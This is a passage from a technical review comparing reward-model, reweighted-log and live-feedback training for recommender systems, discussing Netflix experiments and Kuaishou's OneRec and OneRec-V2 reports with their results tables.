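With exact rewards, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as the logged behaviour. With noisy rewards, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

new value ≥ logged value − 2σ × √(2 × log(2N/δ))

where N is the number of items and σ measures the noise. The noise must average zero for every item, be independent across items, and rarely be extreme.

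They describe this bound as informative even for large catalogues, because the possible loss grows only with the logarithm of N. But with 3,706 films, noise of one star and δ = 5%, it allows the average rating to fall by 9.8 stars, which is impossible on a five-star scale. The bound rules out nothing unless the noise is below about 0.4 stars. A second bound shows that a higher temperature makes the policy less sensitive to noise, but this bound can also be very loose, so the team recommends choosing λ by testing.

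The experiments used two sets of MovieLens film ratings, a set of Amazon book ratings and private Netflix data. PPO and DPO relied on a learned reward model, while the two weighting methods used recorded ratings. The table first gives the share of test cases in which the policy's top ten included an item the user rated at least 4.5, then the reward model's average score for the policy's recommendations.

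| Training | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 24.1%, score 3.87 | 30.4%, score 3.74 | 5.9%, score 4.28 |
| DPO | 1.6%, score 3.37 | 3.7%, score 4.40 | 0.2%, score 4.86 |
| PPO | 6.7%, score 4.48 | 21.4%, score 3.75 | 1.8%, score 4.45 |
| Weight = rating | 26.1%, score 3.66 | 31.6%, score 3.79 | 6.3%, score 4.34 |
| Exponential weights | 27.1%, score 3.69 | 32.4%, score 3.86 | 6.4%, score 4.34 |

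On the Netflix data, exponential weighting nearly doubled the hit rate of linear weighting, while DPO's hit rate was 99% lower. On the public data, the gain over linear weighting was small. On MovieLens 1M it was about 16 more hits in 1,530 test cases, which could be chance. The best temperature was usually between 0.5 and 1, and results were worse on either side, as in the invented example.

Chidambaram and colleagues attribute the collapse of PPO and DPO to over-optimisation, and say that these two methods had the highest reward-model scores on all four datasets. In their figures, one of the two did have the top score on each dataset, but the DPO policy had the lowest score on MovieLens 1M. Over-optimising the reward model can't explain that policy's collapse, so something else must have gone wrong in training.

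The reward model was also weak. On the three public datasets, it had a larger squared error than predicting each item's average rating. A production ranker with far more inputs might do better, and the researchers accept that PPO and DPO could work well with a reward model that generalises. But Li and colleagues' reward model for Amazon beauty products did beat a ranking by estimated item averages, putting the right item in its top ten for 7.0% of users against 1.3%, and the policies they trained on it still narrowed to far fewer items.

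The comparison has no live test, and its hit rates favour methods that stay close to the log.

Netflix still uses learned rewards in practice. *GenRec: An LLM-Backed Recommendation Ranker at Netflix* (2026), which is unrelated to JD.com's system of the same name, also weights logged examples, but it uses separate reward models to set the weights. These models give more weight to engagements that bring members back or lead them to explore the catalogue. This lets Netflix reward something broader than a rating, but it means depending on predictions again, though only for items that members engaged with.

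### OneRec's learned preference score

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates recommendations for Kuaishou's two main apps, Kuaishou and Kuaishou Lite. The model is rewarded using the P-Score, which a neural network learns from clicks, long views, likes and other actions. The network can combine these signals differently for each user, but engineers still set how much each signal counts in the network's training. OneRec generates 512 videos for each user in a 1% subset, and each video's P-Score provides its reward. Reinforcement learning uses no KL penalty, because supervised training runs alongside it and keeps the model stable.

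Before using the P-Score, the OneRec team tried a simpler reward, the predicted chance that a user watches a video through. In one test, it compared sampling the training candidates from a fixed, pretrained model with sampling them from the current policy. Sampling from the current policy raised the predicted reward by 5.6%, but the live gain in time spent in the app over the traditional system rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team calls this "slight reward hacking" and attributes it to the definition of the reward.

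That explanation points to a proxy gap as much as a fidelity gap. Watch time rose by 0.8%, so some of the predicted improvement was real. But users in both groups watched almost 14% fewer videos than with the traditional system, probably because the reward favoured videos that hold attention longer. With the P-Score, reinforcement learning increased time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, and also increased the number of videos watched.

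The P-Score did not account for content farms, which are accounts that mostly repost other people's videos. Without extra filtering, OneRec showed more of their clips. The team reduced the reward for these clips whenever their share passed a limit, which cut their exposure by 9.6% without hurting watch time. This fix required someone to notice the problem and be able to identify the clips.

The reward model nevertheless helped in live use. Without it at serving time, OneRec roughly matched the old system, with gains in app time of 0.01% and 0.06%. When OneRec also used the reward model to choose among the generated videos, the gains rose to 0.54% and 1.24%. A reward model can therefore be useful for choosing among candidates, despite Netflix's evidence against optimising one.

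### OneRec-V2 and live feedback

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) replaces the predicted reward with what users did. Long videos get more viewing time, so the software compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. Suppose someone watches 24 seconds of a 30-second clip, and 18 of her last 20 viewings of clips of similar length lasted no longer than that. The score is 18/20 = 0.9. Videos with scores in the top quarter of a batch get an advantage of +1, videos the user marks as disliked get −1, and everything else gets 0.

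These rewards contain no prediction error, but they exist only for videos that users have seen. When the older pipeline chose the video, Kuaishou doesn't know the probability of that choice, so it sets the ratio ρ to 1 in training. This leaves the older pipeline's exposure bias uncorrected.

OneRec did better when its training included feedback on its own recommendations. When it was trained only on feedback on the older pipeline's recommendations, time in the app rose by 0.17% on Kuaishou, but comments fell by 5.0% and videos watched by 0.9%. When the team added feedback on OneRec's recommendations, time in the app rose by 0.23%, comments by 6.4% and videos watched by 0.7%. By then OneRec was handling a quarter of all traffic, which produced enough of this feedback.

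The team also ran a live comparison of the reward model, user feedback and a combination, all relative to the first OneRec.

| Live measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou: time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Kuaishou: likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Kuaishou: comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Kuaishou Lite: time in app | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
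| Kuaishou Lite: likes | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Kuaishou Lite: comments | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

The user feedback reward beat the reward model by 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points on time in the app, less than the 0.1% that Kuaishou normally treats as significant. The reward model did much better on likes and comments. But the test changed both the source of the reward and what it measured, because the P-Score combines many goals while the feedback reward is mostly about viewing time. Comparing rewards based on predicted and recorded viewing time, using the same formula for both, would show how much prediction errors hurt performance.

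The version of OneRec-V2 that Kuaishou deployed uses only user feedback. In a week-long test, it raised time in the app by 0.47% on Kuaishou and 0.74% on Kuaishou Lite compared with the first OneRec, although it handled only some of the requests. When it handled all of them in a smaller test, comments rose by 29% and 17%, but views of new videos with little history fell by 45% and 37%. OneRec-V2 also has a new architecture, so the rewards may not have caused this drop, but they could make it worse because a video that nobody sees earns no reward.

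The first OneRec could score 512 videos for one user at once, whereas getting live feedback on them would require showing her every one, including the bad ones. Live data on viewing time arrives quickly, but a user may take weeks to decide to stop using the app. The team acknowledges that its reward relies on a rule connecting short-term viewing to long-term value, and that it doesn't optimise long-term value directly.

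### Two new videos

Suppose two new videos appear on a service like Kuaishou. The first is a plumbing lesson that 60% of people doing home repairs would finish, but a reward model predicts only 20%. The second is a prank clip with a teasing title. The model correctly predicts that 70% of viewers will finish it, but most of them regret watching it.

| Training method | Plumbing lesson | Prank clip |
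|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a constraint | Stays rare, because the reward is too low | Spreads as far as the constraint allows |
| Reweighted log | Gets no weight until someone has watched it | Gets a high weight each time someone finishes it |
| Live feedback | Earns its true reward, but only if the service shows it | Earns a positive reward from most viewers |

Making a small share of recommendations random would solve the first problem for the last two methods. It wouldn't help with the prank clip, because people finish it in every recorded viewing.

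Netflix tries to address that problem in the reward itself. *GenPage* (2026) describes a model that builds the whole Netflix homepage. The company tunes the model's reward system through A/B tests to match long-term satisfaction. A series watched in one night earns a higher reward than a film abandoned after ten minutes, and an abandoned title can count against the page. This kind of reward could penalise the prank clip, but only if the tests run long enough for viewers' regret to affect their behaviour.
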